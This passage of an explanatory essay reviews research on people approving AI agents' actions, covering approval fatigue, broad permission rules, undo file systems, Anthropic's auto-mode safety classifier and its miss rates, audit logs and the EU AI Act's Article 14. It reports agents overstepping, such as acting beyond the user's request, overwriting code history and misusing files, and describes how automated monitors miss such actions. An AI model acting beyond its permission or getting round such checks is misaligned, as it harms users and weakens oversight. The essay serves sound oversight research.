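In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files on people's own computers. The reports covered confirmed damage and leaks, demonstrated attacks, and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do (six reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever code that file contains, so even a careful reader can't tell from the prompt what it will do.

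These numbers don't give a failure rate, because people write reports when something goes wrong and seldom when a prompt has led them to refuse a bad command. The cases do show that damage can be lasting, since users couldn't fully recover from 40% of the incidents and attacks whose outcome was known.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

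The true picture may be worse, because people are poor judges of their own checking. In the programming study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed a silent defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, since those who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally felt they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

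Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. If Dana approved her last twenty emails without reading them, software that learns rules from her past decisions would turn that inattention into a lasting rule. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals for one recipient and ask the user to confirm a rule for that recipient alone. This confirmation is a useful safeguard only if the user reads the proposed rule.

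### Fewer prompts, better prompts and undo

One way to reduce fatigue is to ask people for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study that accounts for reviewers getting tired, finds that sending them more actions can make oversight less safe, but it didn't test people. In Yan's experiment, screening cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10 while keeping all seven overreach actions, and people blocked no more than they did without screening. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a long working day. But the result does show that a shorter list won't make people refuse actions they are inclined to accept.

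Standing rules can also reduce prompts, but only if they settle the decision in advance. "Never read my bank account" does this, while "ask before spending money" still leaves Dana to judge each purchase. In the simulated day, both actions that read private data were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything necessary. Yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". That was a reasonable choice, because they didn't know what the agent would try to read and the four broad categories didn't let them be more precise.

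Programmers often give agents permissions that are too broad. According to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Many had allowed any program written in a common language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A safer rule would name a specific action, recipient or spending limit.

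The timing of approval requests matters as well as their number. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that participants disliked confirming only at the end, when an early mistake might already have spoiled the later steps. But one participant said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step. A single approval just before Dana's nonrefundable purchase is a compromise between checking only at the end and checking every step.

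Better prompts seem to help, but they take longer. At the median times in the table, fifty decisions would take about 14 minutes with the short description and 28 minutes with the stated consequence. People probably wouldn't spend that long every day, so detailed prompts make most sense for a few important actions. How much the layout helps is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two prompts in the table was 7.9 points, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each prompt.

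A clearer display can make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Plan review could help in a case like the auditor's, because someone reading a plan to put "all invoice data" in the file could object before the agent created it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate computers, which found that the strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them. This is another reason to have software enforce a plan's limits instead of relying on the person to notice when the agent departs from them.

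Undo lets a person judge what an agent has done, which is often easier than predicting what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts or discards them. Users are asked in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password file. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other 3, the changes were held for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual (99%) with fewer interruptions.

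The researchers didn't test whether users would have noticed the three remaining problems. The programming study gives reason to doubt it, since its participants also inspected finished work and missed most of the silent defects. Dana can restore a deleted draft, but she can't unsend an email that Tom has read or make a stolen password secret again, so she still needs the approval step for actions that can't be undone.

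### What automated review can't decide

The 89% catch rate is a strong argument for letting a model do most of the routine checking, but false alarms matter too, since a check that blocked everything would catch 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for an earlier version. The checking model is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

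This version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's employees. It also allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed change to some code hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's history.

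Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so the question now applies beyond programming.

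In the simulated day, the screening model was given the user's task and flagged all seven overreach actions. Automatically blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all seven, but it would also have stopped the airport ride the user had asked for and two other required actions. When the participants decided instead, they let 46% of the overreach through.

The participants were entitled to change their minds, since the money and information were their own, at least in the story. Approving something beyond the original request was therefore not necessarily a failure of human review. A model can warn Dana that insurance wasn't part of her request, but only she can decide to add it. If the model decides for her, she either loses the chance to buy it or pays for something she never agreed to.

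It therefore makes sense for software to block actions that almost nobody would want, such as wiping a drive or sending passwords to a stranger, without relying on Dana to notice them. It should ask her about preferences and consent, where her answer adds something the model doesn't have. Anthropic says auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes infrastructure. The testers' results suggest that careful review is rare when prompts keep interrupting other work, but they don't show that it's impossible under better conditions.

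Handing over the routine decisions could make those conditions harder to meet. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing agents wears down the abilities it requires. It suggests, among other things, having a second person review consequential actions. But if both people review as the coding testers did, each catching 13.6% of bad commands, and their mistakes are unrelated, they would together catch only 25%, so the second reviewer needs more time or better information than the first.

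Approval also affects who gets the blame. Once Dana has pressed "Allow", the log records her as the person who authorised the action. Holding her responsible is fair if she saw the consequence and had time to think, but much less fair if the prompt was her sixtieth that day and showed only the name of a script. The product's designers chose how often to ask, what to show and which button to make easiest, and at work her employer may have chosen the settings. If those choices made her click almost automatic, she shouldn't bear all the responsibility.

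Somebody still has to answer for a bad decision when a model approves an action instead of a person. Dana can't explain why a model allowed a purchase she never saw, but the law may treat the agent as her tool and hold her to the purchase. The log should record whether a person, a standing rule or a model allowed each action, who set the rule, and what the person saw on the screen. In the practitioner survey, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity.

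### What Article 14 requires

EU law requires human oversight of some AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the relevant text of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026. It covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, so an agent that books one person's travel would normally fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to:

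- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. Uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where this requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

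None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that on 16 June members voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

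Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it doesn't specify what share of bad actions a reviewer must catch. Technical standards could eventually make effective oversight easier to measure. But by October 2026, only one of the standards requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

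The duty concerning automation bias may be particularly hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An employer that gives one reviewer hundreds of decisions a day can undo the benefit of a well-designed screen. Awareness alone may not help much. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants at the outset that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, but the participants still failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects.
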